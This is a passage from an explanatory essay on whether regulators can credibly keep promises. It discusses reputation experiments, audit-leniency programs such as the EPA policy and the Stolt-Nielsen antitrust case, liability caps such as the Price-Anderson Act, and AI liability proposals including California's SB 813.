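| Discretion, and the public later learns the banker's choice | 79 | 70% | 61% |
| Discretion, with both the announcement and the later disclosure | 78 | 71% | 63% |
| Discretion, and the public sees the shock before forecasting | 75 | 68% | 65% |
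| Discretion, with a committee of three | 67 | 78% | 84% |

Payoffs are percentages of the best possible result. Early and late rounds are the first and last 15 of each session, or the first and last 12 in the version that combined announcement and disclosure.

Reputation did very little to hold down inflation. Under discretion, inflation was almost nine tenths of the way from its full-trust level to its no-trust level, and bankers chose significantly higher inflation in every discretionary version than under commitment.

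This isn't because the students were too impatient for reputation to work. With these payoffs, a fully trusted banker gains about 533 points from the best possible surprise but loses 1,600 in each later round if trust never returns. The game lasts five more rounds on average, so the expected loss is 8,000 points, fifteen times the gain. In the running example, the loss is only about two and a half times the gain.

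Poor visibility doesn't explain the failure either. In the basic version, a random inflow of water partly hid the banker's choice. But about a third of the time, the most profitable surprise would result in an amount of water that no honest banker could have produced. Even if people withdrew their trust only in those cases, the expected loss would be about 2,700. Inflation was also no lower when Duffy and Heinemann let the public see the banker's choice after each round.

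The public's reaction seems to have been the weak point, because forecasters adjusted to past behavior rather slowly. Under basic discretion, a 10-unit rise in inflation raised the next forecast by only about 2.3 units on average. A banker who held inflation down got an equally small reward in lower forecasts. The theory allows a permanent boycott, but these students didn't impose one.

Announcements brought a quick improvement that didn't last. When bankers could state how much water they intended to move, without having to follow through, their early payoffs matched those of bankers who were bound by their choice. Much of this came from misleading forecasters, who gave the announcements some weight and underestimated inflation by more than in the other discretionary versions. Later in the sessions, inflation rose and the bankers' advantage shrank. A regulator's promises might look effective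 for years for the same reason, until firms have enough experience with them.

Committees did somewhat better than single bankers in the basic version. One of the eight committees came close to the best outcome, while the other seven behaved much like single bankers. Committees kept their role all session, whereas single bankers changed with every new game, so keeping the same role may have mattered as much as discussion.

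An older experiment by Arifovic and Sargent (2003), which Duffy and Heinemann also describe, had a more encouraging result. Groups reached low inflation in three quarters of the sessions, though some later returned to higher inflation. The banker and the public decided at the same time, so the banker couldn't see a low forecast before exploiting it. In theory the temptation is the same, because a banker who expects a low forecast still gains by exceeding it. Duffy and Heinemann suspect that in practice bankers give in to it more often when they see the forecast first. If they are right, the result is less encouraging for regulators, who always see the finished plant before they set the price.

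### How far can students stand in for regulators?

The students in the water experiment earned about $37.50 on average for two to three hours, which is a high stake only by laboratory standards. Duffy and Heinemann expect differences between versions of the game to carry over to the real world better than exact numbers do. This is reasonable for the gap between commitment and discretion, because the students faced the same payoffs in both versions and any difficulty with the task should have affected both.

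The laboratory evidence gives weaker support to the conclusion that reputation fails. To build a reputation, people must give up something now for a benefit that depends on how others will interpret their choice, and a few hours may not be long enough to learn this. A real regulator has staff, written precedents and colleagues who remember the last dispute, and the firms it regulates employ people to study its every decision. The committees' better results suggest that such continuity helps, but eight committees are too few to show how much.

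Larger stakes would not clearly make reputation more effective, because officials would have more to lose from distrust but also more to gain from a breach, and the patience condition depends on the ratio of the two. The experiments also left out elections and angry customers. The water experiment avoided words such as "promise", which may have removed the reluctance many people feel about breaking one.

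The forecasters' incentives also differed from a utility's. They lost money only when they guessed wrong, so someone who expected high inflation and got it lost nothing, whereas a utility that expects a price cut has to give up a profitable project. The peasant's choice is closer to the utility's, and reputation did help somewhat in that game.

Neither game included long-lived capital. The peasant's beans lasted only one harvest, so a dictator who lost the peasant's trust suffered the consequences in the next round. A regulator whose utilities have just finished building can go ten years or more before that happens.

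## Can a regulator credibly promise not to punish what an audit reveals?

A company can't take back information it has shown inspectors, and a regulator can do more with that information than impose a penalty. It can also tighten the rules the company must meet, or pass the information to people who made no such promise, such as prosecutors or injured customers' lawyers.

How soon the regulator needs the company's help again depends on what the audit covers. Facts about a bank's trading positions, or about an AI model that a government wants to test, become outdated within months, so the regulator soon has to ask for more. A confession to an old crime is useful for years, and the regulator doesn't need a second one from the same company. In that case, the regulator's only reason to keep its promise is what other companies will conclude if it doesn't.

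Audits also make the temptation to break a promise unpredictable. In the running example, a breach gains the government 15 and loses it 38 in cooperation. Suppose instead that nine audit findings in ten are minor and punishing them gains the regulator only 5 each, while the tenth is a scandal worth 60. The average gain is 10.5, well below 38, but the regulator decides case by case and will break its promise over the scandal, because 60 exceeds 38. A company that discovers a scandal can work this out and will keep quiet, so the regulator hears about the minor problems but not the one it most needs to know about.

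### Hiding good performance

Companies may have reason to hide good results as well as bad ones. Suppose a regulator allows a price of 100 this year, watches what the company spends, and then fixes the price at that level for the next five years. The company can provide the service for 80, but the regulator doesn't know this. With invented numbers and a δ of 0.95, the company's choices look like this:

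| What the company does this year | Profit this year | Today's value of profit over the next five years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wastes 20 and spends 100 | 0 | 86 | 86 |

The company does better by wasting money for a year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, after a tool that turns in only one direction. Soviet factory managers who beat one year's production target usually got a higher target the next year. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole modelled a planner who learns about a firm's productivity from its results and revises the firm's incentives accordingly.

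The regulator could promise to leave the price at 100 whatever the audit reveals, but once it sees a cost of 80, it can save customers 20 a year by breaking that promise. It could instead pay the company a bonus of 66 up front to compensate for the lower price later. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, showed that such a bonus can attract high-cost firms. A company whose costs are really 100 might postpone maintenance for a year, report a cost of 80, collect the bonus and leave the business before the lower price takes effect. They also proved that if a firm's efficiency can lie anywhere within a range, no payment scheme will get every firm to reveal its efficiency at the start.

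A promise not to punish does not stop a regulator from tightening the rules based on what an audit reveals. If an audit shows that a chemical plant can easily keep its emissions at 60 units when the limit is 100, the regulator can lower the limit to 60 without penalizing anyone.

### When closer monitoring produces less information

So far, the company has known the facts and decided whether to reveal them, but it may also decide not to find out. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, study a bank that builds its own risk models and a regulator that uses them to decide whether the bank may invest in a project. Their example has four equally likely states of the world.

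| State | Chance that the project succeeds | Project's value overall | Project's value to the bank's shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last two columns differ because the bank's lenders bear part of the loss if the project fails. In state 2, this makes a bad project attractive to shareholders. In state 3, the bank owns other assets that it would lose to its lenders, so shareholders would rather not take the risk.

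The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a crude one that shows only whether the state is 1. Suppose the regulator sees everything the bank builds. With the detailed model, the regulator would allow the project only in state 4, and shareholders would gain 0.15 on average. With the crude model, the regulator would allow the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project is worth doing on average across those three, and shareholders would gain 0.185. The bank therefore builds only the crude model.

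If the regulator agrees to look only at the crude model, the bank builds both and uses the detailed one privately to avoid investing in state 3. Shareholders gain 0.205, and the average value of the project to everyone rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so the regulator does better without seeing the detailed model.

This works only if the bank believes that the regulator won't look. Once the detailed model exists, the regulator could use it to stop the investment in state 2 as well, which would raise the average value to 0.15. If the regulator decided at the start of a year to break its promise and look, it would gain 0.05 on average that year. If the bank then never built a detailed model again, the regulator would lose 0.05 in every later year. The patience condition gives a threshold of only 0.5, so reputation could support this promise fairly easily, provided the bank finds out when the regulator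 has looked.

Sometimes the regulator should look at everything. If the bank owes its lenders 0.8 instead of 1, its shareholders bear more of the losses and want the detailed model even if the regulator will see it. In the general model, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from extra information. A bank that gains very little would build a detailed model only if monitoring were so light that the regulator would learn almost nothing from it.

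Banks seem to keep their best information from regulators. Leitner and Yilmaz cite a study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig of German banks that had begun using their own models to set capital requirements. The banks reported lower default risks for loans covered by the models than for loans still under the older rules, yet the loans covered by the models carried higher interest rates and defaulted more often. This is evidence that banks understate risk in their reports, but it doesn't show that closer monitoring would lead them to gather less information.

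### The EPA's Audit Policy

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has promised leniency to companies that audit themselves. An EPA fine takes back what a company saved by breaking the rules and adds a *gravity-based* penalty that depends on how serious the violation was. Under its Audit Policy, EPA waives the gravity-based penalty if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, and cuts it by 75% if the company found it another way. The agency also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution and not to routinely ask for audit reports.

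The company has to report the violation in writing within 21 days and usually fix it within 60. It must also come forward before EPA would probably have found the problem itself. The policy doesn't cover repeated violations, breaches of an existing order, or violations that caused serious harm or might have created an "imminent and substantial endangerment". EPA has also never agreed to treat audit reports as legally privileged, which would stop it from demanding them. The policy therefore leaves the agency considerable discretion to use what it learns.

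Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others that had not. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same recent record of air-pollution inspections, violations and enforcement actions. Toffel and Short then followed both groups for up to five years.

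| Change after disclosure, compared with similar facilities | All disclosers | Clean past record | Poor past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |

Companies had reason to fear that disclosing violations would bring more scrutiny. EPA had carefully avoided promising fewer inspections, and a former agency lawyer told Toffel and Short that colleagues tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, while another said he would be more suspicious. On average, inspectors were more lenient than the policy required. Toffel and Short's published article (2011) likewise found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that disclosed, and that those companies' compliance improved.

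The matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't rule out that managers who had already decided to clean up were also the ones who chose to disclose. EPA may also have had little temptation to punish what companies disclosed. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared disclosed violations with those that EPA found itself, and concluded that the typical disclosure was relatively minor. More than 90% concerned reporting or record-keeping. We would expect this from the example of the scandal, but there are other possible explanations. Paperwork errors are easy to find in an audit, and the policy excludes the most serious violations. Companies might also disclose small problems to distract attention from large ones. Whatever the reason, EPA's restraint over paperwork violations is weak evidence of what it would do if a company disclosed something that could put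 its executives in prison.

Fear of getting caught may matter more than trust when companies decide whether to come forward, since a company that doesn't expect to be caught gains little from a promise of leniency. In an earlier draft, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007), Toffel and Short reported that facilities were more likely to disclose if EPA had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for closer attention.

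By 2021, EPA was using a website to receive and automatically process disclosures of civil violations. Automatic processing could make the promise easier to believe because it gives officials less chance to change their minds, but it suits routine violations best.

### The Stolt-Nielsen case

Since 1993, the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division has promised not to prosecute the first member of a cartel that reports it, as long as the company meets certain conditions. In 2004 it revoked that protection from Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company that had already handed over its evidence. The facts are unusually well documented because Judge Kauffman (2007) set them out in *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al* after a long evidentiary hearing.

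Stolt-Nielsen runs parcel tankers, ships that carry chemicals and other liquids for several customers at once. In 1998 it illegally agreed with two rivals, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, to divide up customers. Early in 2002 its chief lawyer found a memo about the arrangement and told the chairman. The company then adopted a strict antitrust policy, held compulsory training around the world and told its competitors about the new rules. The lawyer resigned in March and later sued the company, alleging that the crimes were continuing.

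The *Wall Street Journal* reported the lawsuit that November, and the Antitrust Division began to investigate. Stolt-Nielsen applied for leniency within days. On January 15, 2003, the two sides signed an agreement that the division had drafted. The company stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part in the cartel once it discovered the conduct, and promised to cooperate fully. In return, the division promised not to prosecute the company for anything it had done in connection with the cartel before that date.

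The company's employees gave the division a list of the customers the cartel had divided up, along with other incriminating documents. With their help, the division obtained guilty pleas from both rivals. Odfjell paid a $42.5 million fine, Jo Tankers paid $19.5 million, and three of their executives went to prison. Kauffman found that without Stolt-Nielsen's cooperation, the division could not have convicted any company in the industry.

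The division suspended the agreement less than three months after signing it. It said it had evidence that the company had stayed in the cartel until at least the second half of 2002. Police arrested Richard Wingfield, the executive who had supplied the customer list, that June, and the division formally revoked the company's leniency in March 2004. It had not asked Wingfield or the chairman for their side of the story. *High Court Will Not Review Federal Court’s Authority to Block Antitrust Indictment* (2006) reports the division's explanation that top executives had kept meeting competitors.

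Stolt-Nielsen asked a court to stop the prosecution before it began. In *Stolt-Nielsen S.A. v. United States*, Judge Savage (2005) considered whether the government could cancel a leniency agreement on its own authority. He found that the company had not broken the agreement and barred the division from revoking leniency. An appeals court reversed him in 2006 because, under the separation of powers, a court could not forbid the government to bring charges. The company could use the agreement only as a defense once it was charged. By the time the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, a grand jury had indicted the company, the chairman and Wingfield.

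Kauffman dismissed the charges in November 2007. The agreement didn't say when the company's misconduct had to have stopped, and the only date in it was the day of signing. Since the division had written the agreement, he interpreted its ambiguities in the company's favor. He also found that the company had left the cartel. He concluded that there had been fierce competition for three contracts the division presented as examples of continued collusion, and he did not believe the Odfjell witnesses who said otherwise.

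The division may have sincerely believed that the company had lied to it. Leniency for a company that kept its cartel going would have rewarded deceit, and the division had to protect its reputation for strictness as well as its reputation for keeping its word. But it acted on that belief only after it had received the documents, and it kept them. A company considering whether to confess would have struggled to tell this from hold-up. Stolt-Nielsen won, but its executives spent more than four and a half years under threat of prosecution. The appeals court's ruling meant that the next company would also have to wait for an indictment before a judge would hear its case.

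### Did other companies stop confessing?

In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007), officials said they were disappointed but accepted the court's findings of fact. They also called Stolt-Nielsen the only such case in the program's history and promised to run the program in a "transparent and equitable manner".

In 2008 the division rewrote its standard leniency agreement. The new version explained what counted as discovering a violation and promised companies notice and a meeting before the division revoked their leniency. These changes addressed two of the complaints in the Stolt-Nielsen case. Other changes protected the division by requiring applicants to accept the burden of proving that they qualified and to agree not to challenge a revocation in court until after an indictment. In 2022 the division added a requirement to report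 promptly after discovering a violation, so it must also judge whether a company reported soon enough.

*The High Price Of Leniency For Stolt-Nielsen* reports that some people doubted the integrity of the whole program until the court dismissed the charges. It is much harder to say whether those doubts kept anyone from confessing. In June 2004, three months after the revocation, Congress passed a law that raised the maximum corporate fine for cartels from $10 million to $100 million and the maximum prison term from three years to ten. The law also reduced the damages a leniency recipient could owe in private lawsuits. These changes made leniency more valuable just as the revocation made it less certain. Congress's audit office studied the division's figures in 2011 and found little change in the number of applications after the law. The two effects may have cancelled out, or neither may have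 mattered much.

Lost trust is also hard to detect among cartels, because each member knows that another could confess first and leave it facing the full penalty. A member may therefore apply for leniency even if it thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the division will break its promise. A company that alone knows about a leaking tank at its factory doesn't face that pressure, so the same doubt could be enough to stop it from reporting the leak.

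### Sending reports to somebody else

Aviation deals with the problem by keeping names from the regulator. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake and told their own company, but the warning never reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

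NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports to punish people. If the FAA discovers an unintentional violation by other means, it will waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on reports of these with the names attached.

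An official who never sees a pilot's name can't be tempted to punish that pilot, even if the public is angry or the official cares little about next year's reports. NASA could in principle disclose the pilots' names, but it would gain nothing from a penalty and would defeat the program's purpose. In the running example, withholding names reduces G instead of relying on a large L.

Many people evidently trust the system, since they have sent in well over a million reports. Its effect on safety is less certain. Toffel and Short quote congressional auditors who found in 2004 that neither agency had a formal national program to measure how effective it was. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people stay silent. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands far better than it would protect one company in an industry of five, where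 the technical details alone could identify the source.

### Does leniency shelter serious wrongdoing?

A company that expects forgiveness may take less care to obey the law. Suppose it can save 10 by breaking a rule, with a 20% chance of getting caught and paying 60. The expected penalty is 12, so it obeys. If it could confess and pay nothing, it would break the rule, confess and keep the 10. EPA's policy avoids this by taking back the savings. If 10 of the 60 is the money saved, a company that confesses still pays that 10 and gains only the use of the money in the meantime.

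However, taking back the savings means that less doubt about the promise is enough to keep a company quiet. For a company that has just discovered an old violation of this kind, keeping quiet costs 12 on average. If leniency meant paying nothing, the company would confess as long as the chance of the regulator refusing leniency was below 20%. Since leniency means paying 10, confessing costs 10 plus 50 times the chance of a refusal, so the company would confess only if that chance was below 4%. If more frequent inspections raised the chance of getting caught to 40%, keeping quiet would cost 24, and the company would confess as long as the chance of a refusal was below 28%.

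The wording of exceptions therefore matters. The regulator loses little by excluding disasters from the promise, because hardly anyone would have believed that it would forgive one. The exclusion may even make the rest of the promise more credible, since the regulator would be less tempted to break it over smaller violations. But somebody has to decide what counts as "serious actual harm" or, as in Stolt-Nielsen's agreement, "prompt and effective action". In the example above, a company that sees a one-in-ten chance of an official deciding against it will keep quiet, even if its violation was minor and the official would have judged it fairly. A numerical limit, such as the size of a spill, would remove most of that doubt, but some harmful violations just below the limit would go unpunished.

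A regulator could also promise not to use a company's disclosure as evidence, while remaining free to punish the violation if it found proof elsewhere. Serious offenders would then be less safe, and honest companies would still have some reason to come forward. But an inspector who has read the disclosure knows where to look, and the company will rarely be able to prove that the inspector would not have looked there anyway.

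## Can a promise to limit liability survive a disaster?

A regulator that has promised leniency over audits must decide whether to keep its word each time an audit finds a problem, but a cap on a firm's liability for an accident may go untested for decades. Until an accident is bad enough to reach the cap, even an opportunistic government has no reason to lift it, so firms learn almost nothing from the government's leaving it in place.

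The further the harm from an accident exceeds the cap, the more tempted the government is to lift it. Suppose the cap in the running example limits the firm's payments to 40. An accident that does 55 of harm leaves victims 15 short, so G is 15. The government would lose 38 in future cooperation by lifting the cap, so it keeps its promise. An accident that does 100 of harm leaves victims 60 short. The temptation is then as great as in the audit scandal, and the government lifts the cap. It would need a δ of about 0.97 to keep its promise, compared with 0.88 for the smaller accident.

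With these invented numbers, the cap holds in any accident that does up to 78 of harm. A higher cap might therefore protect the firm better. If the cap were 62, an accident that did 100 of harm would leave victims 38 short, and the government would just barely keep its word. The firm would then pay 62 instead of 100, though it would also pay 55 instead of 40 in the smaller accident.

A disaster can also reduce what the government stands to lose by breaking its promise. Within months of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022. A government that no longer wants an industry doesn't need its investment. If a disaster halved the value of cooperation in the example, the future loss would fall to 19, and the government would break the cap of 40 in any accident that did more than 59 of harm.

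Firms may invest even if they expect the cap to fail. If an accident that does 100 of harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, and losing the cap would then cost the firm an extra 60, the firm loses an extra 0.6 a year on average. The business may still be worthwhile with that risk, whereas a firm that expects a regulator to cut its price is certain to lose money.

### The Price-Anderson Act

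The best-known cap of this kind is in the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited total liability for a reactor accident to $560 million. Congress passed it because private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations when an accident could ruin them. Private insurers covered $60 million, and the government promised to pay the other $500 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), such limits were crucial in establishing the industry, and nuclear companies still consider them a prerequisite for building new reactors.

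The industry itself now provides the money for accidents at large reactors.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |

The total is about $16.3 billion. In return for the cap, owners must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But victims might have to wait for their money, because an owner pays no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, and collecting everything would take nearly seven years.

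In 2024 Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Reactors already covered keep their protection for as long as they operate. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear complained in *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* that the House of Representatives had approved the extension without a public hearing.

The distant date is only a limited guarantee, because a later Congress can change the terms, as Congress has already done for plants that were running. A company that built a reactor in the 1960s owed nothing for accidents at other companies' plants. In 1975 Congress made every owner of a large reactor liable for up to $5 million per reactor after an accident anywhere in the country, and in 1988 it raised this to $63 million. Inflation accounts for some of the later increases. So far, Congress has raised the limit only for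 future accidents.

### Two promises that may conflict

People living near reactors that Duke Power planned to build in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in court, arguing that it would deprive them of fair compensation. A federal judge agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The Court considered the cap a reasonable way to encourage private companies to build reactors. It also relied on Congress's promise to review any accident whose damage exceeded the cap and do whatever was needed to protect the public.

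The Court therefore upheld Congress's promise to companies that they would owe no more than a fixed sum, partly because Congress had also promised the public that it would not abandon victims if losses exceeded that sum. Congress can keep both promises if taxpayers pay the difference, but the act doesn't say who will pay. After an accident with losses above the cap, the President must propose a compensation plan and consider a new tax on the industry as one source of money. Congress could thus leave the cap in place and still collect the money from reactor owners, including those that had nothing to do with the accident.

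The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, have exceeded $90 billion. The American liability limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, which would leave Congress to find more than $42 billion.

### What did Three Mile Island test?

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurers were ready to pay their living expenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and that some recipients sent back money they hadn't spent. Litigation lasted until 2003, and insurers paid about $71 million in total.

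That is good evidence that the insurance works in a modest accident, but little evidence about the cap. Private insurers had $140 million available and used only about half of it, so victims had no reason to ask Congress to lift the $560 million limit, and G was close to zero.

The 1988 increase came nine years after Three Mile Island and two years after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. No American utility had ordered a new reactor since 1978, so Congress had little new investment to lose by making owners liable for more. This fits the reputation theory, but Congress had also learned more about how much damage an accident could do, which gave it a good-faith reason to act. No American reactor accident has yet led to liability claims larger than the insurance on a single site.

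### Protection after larger disasters

Other industries have come closer to a test. Under a 1990 law, the operator of an offshore oil rig owed the cost of cleaning up a spill plus up to $75 million for economic losses. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. Senators soon proposed raising the limit to $10 billion and applying it retroactively to the spill. Their bill failed, but BP said it would pay legitimate claims above the limit. After a meeting at the White House in June, it agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for victims.

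Congress therefore never broke its promise, but BP paid as if there were no limit. BP would need permits and leases from the same government for years to come, so the government could put pressure on it without changing the law. The limit might not have protected BP anyway, because it didn't cover gross negligence, and a judge ruled in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent.

Japanese law did not cap nuclear operators' liability, but it excused them if an exceptionally severe natural disaster caused the accident. The strongest earthquake ever recorded in Japan caused the Fukushima accident, but the government decided that the exception didn't apply, so the operator, Tepco, had to compensate victims. Tepco could pay only because the government advanced the money and made other nuclear companies help repay it. The government needed Tepco to supply Tokyo with electricity, which gave it a reason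 to keep the company in business, but not to excuse it from liability.

Within eleven days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the liability of the airlines whose planes had been hijacked to the amount of their insurance. Victims who gave up the right to sue the airlines could apply to a public fund, which eventually paid about $7 billion. So governments don't always turn against firms after a disaster. In this case, the public saw the airlines as targets of the attack, Congress feared that they would go bankrupt, and taxpayers were willing to compensate the victims. Three famous cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. The airlines' protection was also new, so Congress wasn't deciding whether to keep an old promise.

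### Paying victims from a fund

A fund can make a cap easier to keep by giving victims another source of money. If a fund covered 45 of the 60 that victims lack in the running example, the government's temptation would fall back to 15. This assumes somebody has filled the fund in advance. If the government has to borrow the 45 after the disaster, it will be tempted to recover the money from the firm.

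The American program for vaccine injuries has such a fund. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market, and officials feared shortages. A 1986 law therefore required injured people to take most claims to a federal program before suing a manufacturer. The program pays for injuries on an official list without proof of fault, and for others if the claimant shows that a vaccine caused them. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for the awards. People who reject the program's decision can still sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't argue that the vaccine's design was defective.

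Since 1988 the program has paid more than $5 billion, and manufacturers have stayed in the business. Its limit of $250,000 for pain and suffering has not changed since 1986, so inflation has reduced its value. A separate program for emergency medicines protects manufacturers more strongly but compensates victims much less. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims over Covid vaccines and treatments and had paid only a few dozen.

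Congress could end the manufacturers' protection, and the health secretary can change the list of injuries by regulation. A revised list applies to claims filed afterwards, even for earlier injuries. The main threat so far has come from a change of government, not a disaster. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of the program, said he would overhaul it.

A vaccine fund is also easier to run than a disaster fund. Rare injuries among millions of vaccinated people produce a fairly steady flow of claims, which a small tax can cover. A single catastrophe in an industry with a handful of companies could come before a levy had raised much money.

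### California's SB 813

California considered a promise of this kind for AI companies in Senate Bill 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote as an AI bill in March 2025. The amended text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), would have let the state's Attorney General authorize private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured somebody or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defense in a lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct. A rule that protects a firm from penalties or lawsuits if it meets stated conditions is called a *safe harbour*.

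This safe harbour could be withdrawn in several ways. A certifier could cancel a certificate, and the Attorney General could revoke a certifier's authority if a product it had certified caused "a significant harm". The defense also applied only if the product was certified when the injury occurred. Suppose a company released a certified model in January, the model contributed to a disaster in May, and the certifier cancelled the certificate in June. The company would still have a defense against the victims of the disaster, but not against somebody injured in July, even though it had designed and released the model while it was certified. If the company had published the model for anyone to download, it could not take it back.

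The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) was highly critical. In one of its examples, a company notices serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards.

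Fathom, an organization that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill, and 21 individuals supported it. Consumer lawyers opposed it, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, which represent companies the bill would have protected. The Chamber objected that the bill didn't clearly define terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care", and that it excluded industry from the certifying bodies. These groups may have had other reasons to dislike state oversight, but their opposition suggests that they didn't place much value on immunity that depended on how an official interpreted vague words.

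McNerney agreed in April 2025 to weaken the protection. A certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. By June 2026, the bill no longer included that presumption. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) dealt with standards for auditors, and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it unless it was amended.

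Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on September 9, 2026, with the safe harbour removed. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a voluntary system of approved auditors. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the exact meaning is unclear. This provision may add little, since companies could already cite their compliance with good standards as evidence of due care, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025.

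An audit might even hurt a company in court. A companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to describe the remedies for any deficiencies the auditor finds, and auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years. A victim's lawyer who obtained a report could use it to show that the company knew about a problem and did nothing.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they could add to a patchwork of standards. OpenAI's support came after the immunity had disappeared, so it doesn't show that the company would accept audits only in exchange for immunity.

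California's AB 316 also prevents a company from arguing in its defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Governor Newsom signed the bill in October 2025.

### Federal proposals

Members of Congress disagree about whether to limit AI developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works and what its limits are, and update them within 30 days of discovering a new failure. It would have no protection if it acted recklessly. A patient harmed by a bad AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor. Lummis argues that professionals who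 understand a tool should be responsible for how they use it.

That September, Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would instead let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Child-safety groups have backed it, while technology industry groups have criticized it.

A third proposal concerns audits more than lawsuits. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give the auditor unredacted records. A federal center could refer audit findings to the Attorney General for enforcement, so the records a developer shared could become evidence against it.

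| Protection | Who could withdraw it | Could withdrawal reach past conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 version | The certifier, the Attorney General (indirectly) or the legislature | Yes, for later injuries from products already released |
| SB 813 as signed | There is no immunity to withdraw, and courts decide how much an audit counts | Courts would judge past conduct in any case |
| RISE Act | Congress, though a developer could also lose it by failing to update its documents | Only if a repeal applied to earlier errors |
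| AI LEAD Act and Great American AI Act draft | Neither depends on a promise of immunity | Not applicable |

A legislature can try to impose liability for past conduct. In 2019 California gave victims of childhood sexual abuse three years to bring lawsuits whose deadline had already passed, which exposed schools and churches to claims they thought had expired. Courts might reject a law that did the same to AI developers, but a company deciding whether to rely on immunity can't be sure they would.

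### Certainty and care

Supporters of liability limits argue that a company won't build anything if liability could ruin it, and that it will be more open with inspectors if it doesn't fear that their findings will be used in a lawsuit. The 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers protection from liability in exchange for this openness, and certifiers had to plan how developers would disclose the risks and incidents they discovered. Nobody has tried such a scheme for AI, so there is no direct evidence that it would produce more disclosure. Nuclear power provides some evidence about whether caps encourage investment, but AI companies have raised enormous sums without a cap, so the case for capping their liability rests more on disclosure.

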